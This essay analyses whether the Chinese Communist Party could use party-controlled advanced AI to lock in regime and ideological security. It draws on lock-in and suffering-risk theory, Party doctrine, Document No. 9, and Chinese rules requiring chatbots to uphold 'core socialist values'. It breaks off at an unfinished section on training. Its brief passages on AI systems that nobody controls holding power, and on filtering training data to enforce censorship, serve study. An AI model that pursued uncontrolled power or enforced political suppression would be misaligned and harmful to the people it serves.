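# Regime security and ideological security as values that a party-controlled advanced AI might lock in

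## Background: one-party rule, lock-in and suffering risks

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949. Its security doctrine ranks keeping the Party in power (regime security) above every other national security goal, and treats protecting the Party's official beliefs against rival ideas (ideological security) as part of the same task. China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence.

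In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. Their argument would apply equally to a church or a federation of democracies, but a ruling party that already puts its own survival first, such as the Chinese Communist Party, is an obvious candidate for using such a technology. Could the Party make its rule, and the beliefs that justify it, last more or less forever? And how bad would that be compared with the alternatives? Answering these questions requires drawing on both the study of Chinese politics and a young literature about AI and the far future, which has its own vocabulary.

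### The Party and the state

On paper, the Chinese state looks much like others, and all power belongs to the people, who exercise it through a pyramid of congresses. The National People's Congress, at the top, has about 3,000 delegates and is formally responsible for writing laws and supervising the government, but in practice the Party dominates it, as a South China Morning Post primer explains. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, runs the ministries. Article 1 of the state constitution, in NPC Observer's English translation, *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2023), calls the Party's leadership "the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics" and forbids any organisation or individual to disrupt the socialist system. Legislators added the clause on leadership in 2018. Given both provisions, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully campaign for a different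 party to govern.

The Party has its own hierarchy, which runs alongside the state's and outranks it. The *Constitution of the Communist Party of China*, published in official English translation by Qiushi (2023), sets out the rules for this hierarchy. Every five years a National Congress elects a Central Committee, which elects the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary. Xi Jinping has been general secretary since 2012. The South China Morning Post's guide to the leadership describes him as more than first among equals on the seven-member Standing Committee, but it does not call the arrangement an absolute dictatorship, because the other six members also matter.

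Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* calls the result a "dual track". A province, for instance, has a governor, who holds a state post, and a higher-ranking Party secretary, who is often a different person. The two tracks do not share power. According to the political scientist Cabestan, in *The Party runs the show*, the Party makes all the decisions, and its officials carry them out from whatever post they hold, whether in a ministry, a court, the legislature or the army. The Party maintains this arrangement by controlling appointments. OSW's *The Chinese Communist Party* (2020), a report from a Warsaw research institute, attributes all personnel decisions to the Party. Chinese reformers once discussed separating the two tracks, but under Xi they have moved closer together. After a round of mergers between Party and state bodies, the Berlin institute MERICS concluded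 in *The Party leads on everything* that talk of separation was over.

The army is the clearest case. It formally reports to the National People's Congress through a Central Military Commission, but the head of the Party chairs that commission, and the Party claims "absolute leadership" over the armed forces in its charter. The charter also commits the Party to act within the constitution and the law. Because the Party controls the legislature and the courts, no body outside it can enforce that commitment.

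The Party has authority over companies through state regulators and through Party organisations inside the companies. Article 11 of the state constitution gives the state oversight and control of private business, and the regulators who exercise these powers are under Party leadership. The Party charter requires a Party organisation in any enterprise or research institute with three or more full Party members. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major issues. The organisation has a narrower role in a private company, where it carries out Party policy, monitors the firm's compliance with the law and leads the trade union.

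Neither constitution mentions AI developers specifically, but both routes apply to firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot because they are private companies. Chinese rules on AI services also specifically require them to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve. Founders and managers, rather than Party officials, still make most of the technical and commercial choices. The Party's power over these firms is better understood as a power to forbid and to command, which it can use when it cares enough about the outcome.

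These firms are months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag could reach nine. Chinese state media are more optimistic, with China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) putting the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record.

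### Advanced AI and whose wishes it follows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Here it means, following Finnveden and colleagues, AI that can perform every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. Cost matters because an AI that did a police analyst's job at ten times the salary would change little, while one that did it for less would let a government replace all its analysts. The definition does not require superintelligence, and Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well short of human ability in some areas might be enough to make an institution extremely stable. For questions about China, the looser notion of party-controlled advanced AI is often more useful. It means AI that can do most human work and whose goals and use the Party sets.

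An AI is *intent-aligned* if it does what its controller wants, whether or not that is good, so it would help a censor as readily as a doctor. Engineers do not yet know how to guarantee this property in very capable systems, although Finnveden and colleagues suspect that they could with enough time and effort. They warn that if developers keep building more capable systems without solving the problem, the likely alternative to stable human institutions is a world in which AI systems that nobody controls hold power. A party that hopes to govern through AI for centuries therefore needs alignment research to succeed.

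### Lock-in

The side of the road a country drives on is an example of gradual lock-in. Before there were many vehicles, either side would have worked. Then people built junctions, placed signs, bought cars with the steering wheel on one side and formed habits, and changing sides became more expensive every year. It was still possible, and Sweden switched from left to right in 1967. But in 1900 it was hard to predict which side a country would use a century later, and by 1950 the guess had become fairly safe.

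Lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, is this kind of shift on the scale of civilisation. Some important feature of the long-term future locks in at a given time if two things are true:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After it, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability.

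Human extinction is one example. The probabilities in question are meant to be those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. This observer would treat only truly unpredictable things, such as the weather, as chance.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. That is closer to ordinary speech, but it leaves unclear who is unable to change them. Suppose a government hands its administration to AI systems designed never to want a different government. Those systems might have every practical means of changing the regime but no inclination to do so, and it is unclear whether change would then count as impossible. A definition in terms of probability avoids this problem because it requires only that change has become very unlikely.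 The authors admit that this definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its first ideas from a thoughtful one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

*Value lock-in* is lock-in of the values of those who hold power. It is global when an event narrows the many different values that powerful actors might come to support to a much smaller set. All powerful actors then hold values from that set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. Finnveden and colleagues apply the term even to lock-in that eventually ends, provided it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

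The word "all" makes this a demanding standard. If the Party governed China unchanged for a thousand years while other great powers went on arguing about how to live, China's political values would have been stable, but there would be no global value lock-in. The claim about institutions lasting millions of years is similarly conditional, since it concerns an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and equip to defend itself. The claim is also only about feasibility, and the authors say little about how likely anyone is to create such an institution.

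Lock-in can happen gradually. A government could secure its rule for a few decades and use that time to make itself more secure, so that no single year would stand out as the point when lock-in happened. Lock-in is also not always bad. Many people would welcome a permanent ban on slavery, and some stability may be necessary to stop worse values from locking in later.

### Suffering risks

Part of the concern about lock-in is that a bad state of affairs might last a very long time and spread very widely. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni uses David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's definition of suffering risks, or s-risks: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Cosmic significance is relative to everything the long-term future might contain, so the threshold is extremely high. A cruel and permanent government in one country would be a catastrophe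 by any normal standard but might still not reach it. Scenarios that do usually involve settling space or creating enormous numbers of digital minds. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer.

Researchers sort these risks by cause:

- **Incidental** suffering is a side effect of some other goal. A future civilisation might run its economy on vast numbers of digital workers and never ask whether the work is painful for them.
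- **Agential** suffering is deliberate. A dictator with secure power and advanced technology might punish rule-breakers far beyond anything needed to deter others.
- **Natural** suffering happens without anyone's intervention, as when animals on distant planets die of hunger and disease and nobody who could help them does.

Nothing on such a scale has ever happened, and DiGiovanni accepts that the worst cases are probably much less likely than human extinction. But the mechanisms have precedents. Farmers did not set out to make animals suffer, yet technology increased the scale of farming, and the animals had no say. The number of land animals killed each year for meat rose from around 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, and much of that growth came from factory farms.

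Intent alignment would reduce the danger from AI systems that pursue their own goals, but it would also give a malevolent controller a more dependable tool. This is one reason people who worry about s-risks care about who controls advanced AI, as well as whether anyone does.

### The chain of conditions

The fear that the Party might use AI to fix its values for good is really five claims, each of which takes the earlier ones for granted:

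1. The Party gets, or keeps, control of advanced AI.
2. The AI serves regime security and ideological security.
3. Party rule becomes very hard to end.
4. The values of those in power stop changing.
5. The result is worse than what would have happened otherwise.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The Party might not control advanced AI, either because Chinese developers remain behind and someone else's systems determine the outcome, or because the most capable systems obey no one. Control also would not determine what the Party used the AI for. The Party's charter calls economic development its "central task", to which all other work is secondary, and a leadership that took this literally might use most of its AI in factories and hospitals. It might well use AI for surveillance too, since the same chips can serve both purposes. Even an AI used solely to keep the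 Party in office might fail if the Party lost a war or its leaders split.

A party can rule for a long time while its values change, as the Party's own history illustrates. The charter lists the Party's guiding doctrines in the order it adopted them, from Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought through Deng Xiaoping Theory to Xi Jinping Thought. Under Deng, the Party shifted its focus to economic growth and opened the country to foreign business while staying in power. Party members would say that each doctrine develops the last, but a citizen who lived through both the 1960s and the 1990s saw the same party pursue very different aims. If this pattern continued, AI might give China extremely long party rule without any value lock-in. That outcome would also deserve attention, but the Party's aims in the year 2500 would still be undetermined.

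Someone who finds each of the five steps plausible may still overrate the conclusion, because all five must hold. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. If each step had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. At 90% each, it would have about a 59% chance. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps are unlikely to be independent, since an AI that could reliably detect disloyalty among officials would make the regime harder to overthrow and its doctrine harder to revise. It would also be a mistake to dismiss a small probability without considering the stakes, which could include most of the future.

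The last claim, unlike the others, is a comparison. If the alternative is a world of many societies that keep changing their minds, a permanent Party regime looks like a very great loss. If the alternative is human extinction, or rule by AI systems indifferent to everyone, the same regime might be the lesser evil. If it is another government or company using the same technology to lock in its own values, the comparison depends on what those values are.

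## What the Party means by national security and ideological security

Xi Jinping set out the Party's present security doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of a new National Security Commission that he led. The doctrine is usually called the comprehensive national security concept in English, although translators also use "holistic", "overall" and "total". *President Xi Jinping's remarks on national security* (2026), published by the state broadcaster CGTN on the meeting's twelfth anniversary, still calls the concept "fundamental guidance" for security work.

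### Twenty fields of security

Xi had argued for the commission the previous November, and his argument appears in Lanzhou University's *兰州大学校院两级党组织理论学习中心组学习参考* (2025), a reader for Party study groups. He wrote that China faced a double pressure to defend its sovereignty and interests abroad and to maintain political security and social stability at home, and that its existing security bodies were inadequate.

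The 2014 speech greatly widened the range of issues those bodies had to consider. In the official English summary, *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), Xi lists eleven fields: politics, territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, ecology, resources and nuclear security. He also says the Party "should make national security its top priority" if it wants to secure its leading role and unite the country behind socialism.

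By May 2025, when the State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), the list had grown to twenty. *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (Goto, 2025), a briefing from Japan's defence research institute, describes the white paper as the first such document China has released publicly. The white paper replaces information with cyberspace and adds finance, food, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, data and artificial intelligence. The government says the scope of national security will keep changing as the country develops. It treats AI as a source of both new abilities and unpredictable risks. In *全面贯彻总体国家安全观*, Chen (2024), the minister of state security, had already counted AI and data among the newer dangers.

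China's legislators turned the doctrine into law on 1 July 2015. Article 2 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2015) defines national security as a condition in which certain interests face no danger or threat from inside or outside the country, and the capacity to maintain that condition. The interests are the "national regime", sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the welfare of the people, sustained economic and social development, and other major interests of the state.

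The regime comes first on that list. An English version from the Hong Kong government uses the milder term "state power", but the practical meaning is much the same. Almost every country treats the violent overthrow of its government as a security matter, but China, where no other party can lawfully take office, also treats a peaceful attempt to replace the Party as a threat to the nation.

The definition also includes the capacity to stay secure. A state can always increase that capacity, and the definition sets no level that counts as enough. The wording limits this slightly. The Hong Kong version requires only that the listed interests be "relatively" free from danger, and in the white paper the government denies that it seeks absolute security or stretches the concept too far. Article 11 gives each citizen, company, political party and social organisation a duty to safeguard national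 security, and Article 14 makes 15 April an annual day of security education.

### The purpose and the foundation

Article 3 of the law repeats a formula from Xi's speech that now appears in nearly every official text on the subject. The formula makes the people's security the purpose of national security work, political security its foundation, and economic security its basis. Military, cultural and social security are guarantees, and international security is a support.

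In the formula, the people's security is the purpose, but political security, the foundation, comes first because the people's security is held to depend on it. A hospital similarly exists for its patients, but in a power cut its engineers go to the generator first because patients on ventilators depend on it. Xi explains the relation in a passage that the Chinese Academy of Sciences quotes in a set of study questions. He says that the people's security is at the centre and that political security is the fundamental guarantee of both the people's security and the national interest.

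The plainest definition of political security is in a textbook of about 150 pages that the commission's office and the Party's propaganda department produced in April 2022 for officials to study in groups. Political security is the only field of security, military security included, with its own chapter. That chapter, available in English as the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*, defines political security at its most fundamental as safeguarding the Party's "ruling position and leadership status" and the socialist system it leads. It explicitly rules out opposition parties, a separation of powers and parties taking turns in office.

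The white paper contains nearly the same definition, though its English version is softer than the Chinese. The English calls it "vital" to ensure the Party's governing status, while the Chinese calls protecting that status and the socialist system most fundamental. Xi's *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security* (2021), the text of a 2018 speech, names three results that security work must deliver: a peaceful and contented population, continued Party rule and continued national stability. Two years after that speech, in ten instructions published in English as Xi's *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (2023), he told the Politburo to give political security the highest priority.

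The political scientist Greitens (2023) concludes in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress* that political security is essentially regime security. This largely paraphrases the Party's own position. The Party openly puts protecting its rule first, though it disagrees with its critics about why that rule deserves protection.

According to the white paper, officials are to plan security in the other nineteen fields from the standpoint of political security. A food official should therefore care about a bad harvest both because people might go hungry and because they might blame the Party.

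Ranking security first harms economic growth more than any other goal. The Party charter still calls development the central task, and in 2014 Xi described development as the foundation of security and security as the precondition for development. Greitens finds that the emphasis has since shifted toward security. By March 2023 Xi was calling security the foundation of development, and leaders who had once put growth first were describing the two as equally important. As evidence that policy has changed along with the rhetoric, she cites a 2023 crackdown on foreign firms, which the Ministry of State Security reportedly led in place of the economic regulators, at the risk of driving away investors the economy needed. The crackdown shows that the leadership will give up some growth for security, but gives little indication of how much. Greitens also notes that local officials struggle to weigh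 the two because they have clear targets for growth and only vague ones for security.

The formula depends on the factual claim that the Chinese people cannot be secure unless the Party rules. The white paper asserts that without political security China is bound to fragment, and the textbook compares the result to a sheet of loose sand. The case for this claim is mostly historical, and it has some force. Foreign invasion and civil war did terrible damage before 1949, and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia both broke up when their ruling parties lost control. But Taiwan moved from one-party rule to competitive elections in the 1980s and 1990s without collapsing. A defender of the Party could reply that Taiwan is small, while China is vast and ethnically mixed. That is a reason to expect a dangerous transition, but it doesn't show that collapse is certain.

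### Stopping threats before they form

Under the comprehensive national security concept, officials are supposed to act much earlier than in most legal systems, which punish people only after they have done something. Article 9 of the 2015 law prioritizes prevention, Articles 55 to 58 require plans, regular risk assessments and early warnings, and Xi's ten instructions include nipping latent dangers in the bud.

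The reasoning depends on the idea that ordinary problems can spread and become political. Suppose a local bank fails. At first this is a financial problem that only its depositors know about. If they gather outside the branch, it becomes public, and if they start asking why the officials who supervised the bank still have their jobs, it becomes political. The textbook tells officials to intervene early, before private risks become public, non-political risks become political, or local problems spread through the system. The Chinese text of the white paper calls this avoiding "cross-infection", a phrase missing from the English version.

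On this theory, the best time to intervene is before anyone has made a political demand. A government could do this benignly by refunding the depositors in the first week, which would prevent a protest by solving the problem. It could also detain the depositor who started the group chat. The official texts call for early action but do not specify which response an official should choose. Greitens traces one favoured method, the "Fengqiao experience", to the Mao era. Under this method, local people watch for disputes, report them and settle them before they spread beyond the village. After meeting in May 2023, the commission approved a document on risk monitoring and early warning, which persuades her that Xi's language about prevention guides policy.

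When officials stop a possible threat early, they never find out whether it would have become a real one. The textbook also warns that enemies "do not rest, not even for a moment", so someone who accepts this reasoning would not relax after a quiet year and would see a year of unrest as confirming the warning. It is difficult to think of an observation that would convince them that the Party was safe enough.

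The Party calls these enemies "hostile forces", a term that goes back to the Soviet Union of Lenin and Trotsky. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's glossary, the term covers anyone the Party believes is committed to ending communist rule, and writers often use it to blur the line between foreigners and citizens. Officials can then suggest that a domestic protest depends on foreign support without showing which foreigners provided it, or how. The textbook even claims that major incidents on the internet have never come from individuals acting on impulse, and that organisers plan them in advance. The outcome it warns against is a "colour revolution", a name for the mass protests that brought down several governments in former communist countries in the 2000s.

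The Party gives more weight to domestic threats than to foreign ones. A week after Xi's speech, Shen (2014) observed in *Framing China's National Security* that many people had expected the new commission to deal mainly with foreign affairs, but Xi had signalled that the most serious challenges would be at home. Greitens quotes a later formula from Chen Xiangyang, who directs a research centre on the concept, that the internal is the main thing and the external is auxiliary. She finds that even foreign policy has increasingly become a means of making the world safer for the regime.

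The fear of foreign interference has a real basis. The American secretary of state John Foster Dulles said in 1958 that the United States should encourage communist states to change by peaceful means. Greitens mentions that China broke up a network of American informants shortly before Xi took power, and that the CIA publicly acknowledged in 2023 that it was rebuilding. But the doctrine lets officials blame a protest on foreigners who would welcome it, without showing that those foreigners arranged it.

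### Ideas as a line of defence

The 2022 textbook argues that ideological security should concern a security service because people who want to bring down a state often begin by sowing confusion in people's minds, and once ideological defences fail, the others are hard to hold. It allows no compromise in this area and calls for total victory.

The best-known list of dangerous ideas is older than the comprehensive concept itself. On 22 April 2013 the Party's General Office sent officials a confidential notice on the state of the "ideological sphere", which became known as Document No. 9. The full text appears in English in ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013). It warns against seven trends:

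- Western constitutional democracy, with separated powers, competing parties, general elections, independent courts and an army that answers to the nation.
- "Universal values", the belief that freedom, democracy and human rights apply to everyone.
- Civil society, the theory that individual rights come first and the state should not obstruct them.
- Neoliberalism, by which the drafters mean complete privatisation and markets without state control.
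- The Western idea of journalism, in which the press is free of Party discipline and checks the government.
- "Historical nihilism", or accounts of the past that present the Party's record as a series of mistakes.
- Doubts about the reforms since Mao, and about whether the Chinese system is still socialist.

Most of the list in Document No. 9 looks like a rejection of Western liberalism, and the document describes it that way. The last item is different because it covers both liberals who complain that political reform has barely started and Marxists who think that the market reforms have gone too far and that China has become capitalist. A committed communist can therefore endanger ideological security. Each of the seven trends challenges some part of the Party's claim to rule. Document No. 9 makes this link explicit for historical nihilism, stating that to reject the Party's history is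 tantamount to denying the legitimacy of its long-term dominance.

A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the leaked document, and ChinaFile's editors were confident that it was authentic. The journalist Gao Yu later confessed on Chinese television to passing a secret paper to a foreign website, and according to the Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts*, her lawyer came close to acknowledging that it was this one. Televised confessions are poor evidence of guilt, but the case still supports the document's authenticity because the state would have had little reason to call a forgery highly confidential.

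In 2013, ChinaFile's editors were unsure whether Document 9 represented the views of the whole leadership or of one faction. Later events have mostly confirmed that it represented the whole leadership. The 2022 textbook attacks universal values and distortions of Party history in similar language. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* describes a February 2023 notice in which the General Office told law teachers to resist constitutional government, the separation of powers and judicial independence.

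Some people inside the establishment objected. Boehler, in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire*, reported on an essay by Yang Tianshi, a senior scholar and adviser to the State Council. Yang argued that the circular wrongly attributed the people's legitimate calls for reform to hostile forces. His complaint was about accuracy as much as freedom, because a leadership that blames every criticism on enemies will misjudge its own country.

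#### The Soviet lesson

Chinese communists worried about ideological subversion long before the Soviet Union fell. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's editors, Mao blamed it for the turn against Stalin's legacy in Europe and feared that the same could happen in China, a threat known as "peaceful evolution". After the fall of the Berlin Wall and the Tiananmen protests of 1989, Deng Xiaoping accused the West of waging a world war without smoke or gunpowder. The Soviet collapse two years later seemed to confirm this view, since a superpower with a huge army and thousands of nuclear weapons had broken up without losing a war.

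The Party treats loss of belief as an early cause of a party's collapse. According to the textbook, a Marxist party that gives up its faith will crumble and disintegrate, and members without conviction suffer from a "soft bone disease" that leads to political decline, greed and corruption. According to the translators' glossary, a party that fails to contest the West's power to frame debates abroad may also find that its own account no longer persuades people at home. Document No. 9 states that neoliberal policies brought catastrophe to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

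A ruling party would find this account attractive because it blames the failure on a loss of nerve rather than on the system itself. But the causation could also run the other way. Soviet citizens may have stopped believing because the shops were empty and because they had learned what their government had done to their grandparents. If so, stricter control of ideas would hide the symptoms of decline without addressing its causes. The textbook doesn't treat loss of belief as the only danger, either. It calls corruption the problem most lethal to the Party's rule, and warns that a party that fails to govern itself strictly will lose its qualification to rule and then be eliminated by history.

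#### Where ideology meets culture

The 2015 law deals with ideology in its article on culture, Article 23, which commits the state to carry forward traditional culture, practise the core socialist values, resist harmful culture and hold "the initiative in the ideological area". Placing ideology under culture suggests that it is something like heritage, which belongs to the nation and which foreign influence might erode.

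Tang Aijun, who teaches at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its officials, argues that ideological security belongs to both political and cultural security. His 2019 essay, published in English by CSIS as *Ideological Security in the Framework of the Overall National Security Outlook*, adapts China's legal definition of national security. It defines ideological security as a condition in which the state's dominant ideology is relatively free from danger and threat, plus the capacity to keep it so. In Tang's account, ideological security protects the distinctiveness of the national culture and the regime's legitimacy, which is the belief that existing institutions are the right ones for the country. If official ideology can no longer supply that belief, political security is in serious trouble.

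Tying its doctrine to Chinese culture is useful to the Party because defending that culture appeals widely, including to people who have no interest in Marxism. It also lets the Party present an attack on one as an attack on the other. The fit is imperfect, because Marxism is a European import and official ideology has changed a good deal since Mao. According to the textbook, however, the Party has made Marxism Chinese and keeps bringing it up to date.

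Tang also proposes judging an ideology's security by whether it guides other currents of thought and helps to mobilise and unite society, whether the main social classes and most of the public identify with it, and whether the rulers firmly control the institutions that spread it. He explicitly warns against assessing security only by whether ideas are true or false. A government could meet the test of control but fail the test of identification if it ran every newspaper and school while the public privately believed none of what they taught, as seems to have happened in parts of Eastern Europe before 1989. Officials would find it hard to detect this failure because they can't see private belief as easily as they can see their own control.

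#### Who has to enforce it

The Party expects its leaders, as well as its censors, to protect ideological security. Document No. 9 makes leaders at every level responsible for ideology in their own territory and calls on them to put it high on the daily agenda and resolve problems pre-emptively. The 2022 textbook describes a formal accountability system in which Party committees answer for their areas. In schools and universities, the duty falls specifically on Party secretaries and administrators. The textbook forbids using "academic freedom" as cover for attacks on Marxism. It also tells officials to be warriors, not gentlemen, and criticizes those who stay out of a fight to protect their reputations.

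The textbook also extends the Party's rules for newspapers to any platform that carries news or can mobilise public opinion, and requires controls on who may work there. Later rules on AI services apply the same doctrine to the text those services generate.

Officials in this system have more reason to fear letting a forbidden article spread than blocking a harmless one. If a forbidden article spreads, the failure can be dated and traced to a responsible person, whereas blocking a harmless one usually only annoys its author. Officials therefore probably remove more than the doctrine requires and report fewer problems to their superiors than they find. Greitens's observation that security has no clear measure of success supports this inference, since officials who cannot prove success will try hard to avoid a visible failure.

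### Whose security comes first

There are two competing accounts of what the Party means by national security. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in the introduction to *Ideological Security as National Security*, its translation of Tang's essay, that national security under Xi has become a "highly expansionist political-ideological construct" that takes in nearly all policymaking. Together with the definition of political security, this argument easily leads to the conclusion that "national security" now means the Party's survival.

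In the official account, it is a mistake to ask whose security comes first. The white paper describes the Party, the people and the country as an inseparable whole, and says that no attempt to set the people against the Party will succeed. Xi said in 2018 that the people's security, political security and the supremacy of the national interest were three elements of an indivisible whole.

Much evidence fits both accounts. In the white paper, the government reports 0.44 homicides per 100,000 people in 2024, a life expectancy of 79 and an 11 percent fall in workplace accidents in one year. These are real benefits to ordinary people, but a party intent on survival would also want to provide them, because safe and healthy citizens have fewer reasons to rebel. Most of the work in the twenty fields is of this kind, and any government would have to do much of it. That counts against the cruder form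 of the critics' view, that talk of the people's security is only a disguise.

The government also cites unnamed surveys in which more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents trust it. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some respondents will keep their doubts to themselves in a country where officials may treat criticism of the Party as a security problem. And if support were as broad and deep as the figure implies, the leadership should not have been so alarmed by seven ideas circulating on blogs and in seminars.

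The accounts can be told apart only where the interests diverge, and Document No. 9 provides a case. It says that Western anti-China forces and domestic dissidents have recently been making a fuss about asset disclosure by officials, about fighting corruption through the internet and about media supervision of the government. Asset disclosure means that officials publish what they own, which lets the public notice when an official has more than their salary could explain.

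The public and the nation both have an interest in citizens' campaigns to expose corruption, because corrupt officials steal from them. The Party's interest is divided. Its textbook calls corruption the problem most likely to overthrow it, so exposure should help the Party in the long run. But each scandal makes the Party look worse now, and citizens who have learned to investigate county chiefs may go on to investigate ministers. Document No. 9 gives priority to the immediate danger, objecting that such campaigns "stoke dissatisfaction with the Party and government".

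The same notice praises the new leadership's fight against corruption, and the textbook calls for zero tolerance, but the Party objects to other people joining the fight on their own initiative. According to the textbook, Mao was asked before he took power how the Party would escape the usual decline of dynasties, and he answered that the people would supervise the government. The textbook says the Party has since found a second answer, "self-revolution", in which it inspects and corrects itself.

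If national security means Party survival, we would expect the Party to fight corruption with tools it controls and block tools it does not, even where outsiders would catch more corrupt officials. The official account permits the same policy on the grounds that independent campaigns divide the people from the Party, and that the people, including those who run the campaigns, cannot be secure without it. This argument requires the Party to have no interests of its own, which the textbook claims is the case. Yet a few lines later the textbook calls for expelling members whom interest groups have captured, and it condemns cliques inside the Party that plunder the state. A Party with no special interests is an ideal, and the actual officials who decide which complaints are hostile have interests like anyone else's.

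The two readings therefore differ far more on the justification for the Party's conduct than on the conduct itself. The interests of the people, the nation and the Party often coincide, and then their ranking hardly matters. When they conflict, the Party has to treat the citizens concerned as dupes or enemies, because on the official view the Party and the people cannot be in conflict. A citizen who thinks the Party has misjudged them has no independent court to appeal to and no other party to vote for.

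The texts say little about how long the doctrine should apply. The white paper refers to the Party's "long-term governance", and the textbook discusses making institutions more mature and "set in stone", but neither gives a date at which the Party might safely let someone else govern. Someone writing the doctrine as instructions for an AI system would find a clearly stated highest priority but no condition under which it expires.

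## How political requirements are built into Chinese AI models

Since August 2023, any company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has had to make it uphold the core socialist values. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; AGORA's English copy) sets this requirement. Seven government bodies issued the measures, including the police ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator with which companies register their services.

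The twelve values include freedom and democracy as well as patriotism, and a developer could not tell from them what a model should say about a strike or an election. The list of banned content in Article 4 is more useful to an engineer. A service may not produce text that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The article also bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Many governments ban some of this content, but the clause on the nation's image goes further than most because an accurate account of a famine could violate it.

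Regulators first proposed stricter rules. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, which draws on Reuters and CNN, the draft of April 2023 would have required a government review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version dropped the fines, limited the review to services offered to the public, and asked companies to take effective measures instead of guaranteeing results. These changes fit Article 3, which gives development and security equal weight.

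A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the numerical targets that the measures leave out. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published it in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). A vendor's catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes the standard as recommended, so it is not binding in itself. But its drafters meant it to support registration and testing, and a company that ignored it would need another way to satisfy the regulator. DeepSeek, Baidu, the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei, and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft the standard.

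The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of the core socialist values and closely follow the content banned by Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine. A safety team in California would recognise most of these risks. Chinese developers use much the same methods to stop a model from insulting women as to stop it from criticising the Party.

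### Choosing the training text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, so a developer can influence it first by choosing the documents. Under the standard, the developer takes a random sample from each source before collecting anything. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer must leave out the whole source. A source can be an entire website, so if 6 of 100 sampled pages on a Hong Kong news site contained such information, the developer would have to exclude the whole site, including the acceptable pages.

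After collection, the developer samples each source again, then filters all the text using keywords, human spot checks and classifiers (small AI models that sort text into categories). Inspectors can test the result by reading at least 4,000 items, of which 96 percent must be clean. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98 percent must be clean. A developer that uses foreign text must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, though the standard gives no ratio. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

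These thresholds still let through a lot of forbidden material. Two percent of a collection of trillions of words is tens of billions of words, enough for a model to learn what happened in 1989 or what Chinese dissidents argue. Filtering probably makes a model less fluent on such subjects, but a developer that wants the model to reliably stay silent on them has to train it to do so later.

A companion standard covers training data in more detail. CSET notes in its introduction to an earlier draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that "safety" in this context includes censoring criticism of Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China, as well as protecting people from physical harm.

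The state also helps supply training text. On 15 September 2026 an industry body, the Cyber Security Association of China, released the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0. IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives its size as 120 gigabytes. The association built the corpus with the national internet emergency centre and companies including Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Developers can get it by registering and verifying their identity.

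The announcement describes the text as high-quality and trustworthy and mentions "strict" processing, but not a political filter. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, suggests that the compilers may have removed ideologically suspect material. This is a guess, though a reasonable one given who supervised the work. The relative scarcity of Chinese web text is also an ordinary reason to build such a collection. Cowhig quotes figures that put Chinese at about 4 percent of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, against about 42 percent for English.

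The 120-gigabyte corpus is too small to determine a model's politics. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so that much plain text would hold about 40 billion characters, well under one percent of a leading model's training data. The corpus's main political use may be as a source that developers can add without worrying about the 5 percent limit.

### Training the model to answer and refuse

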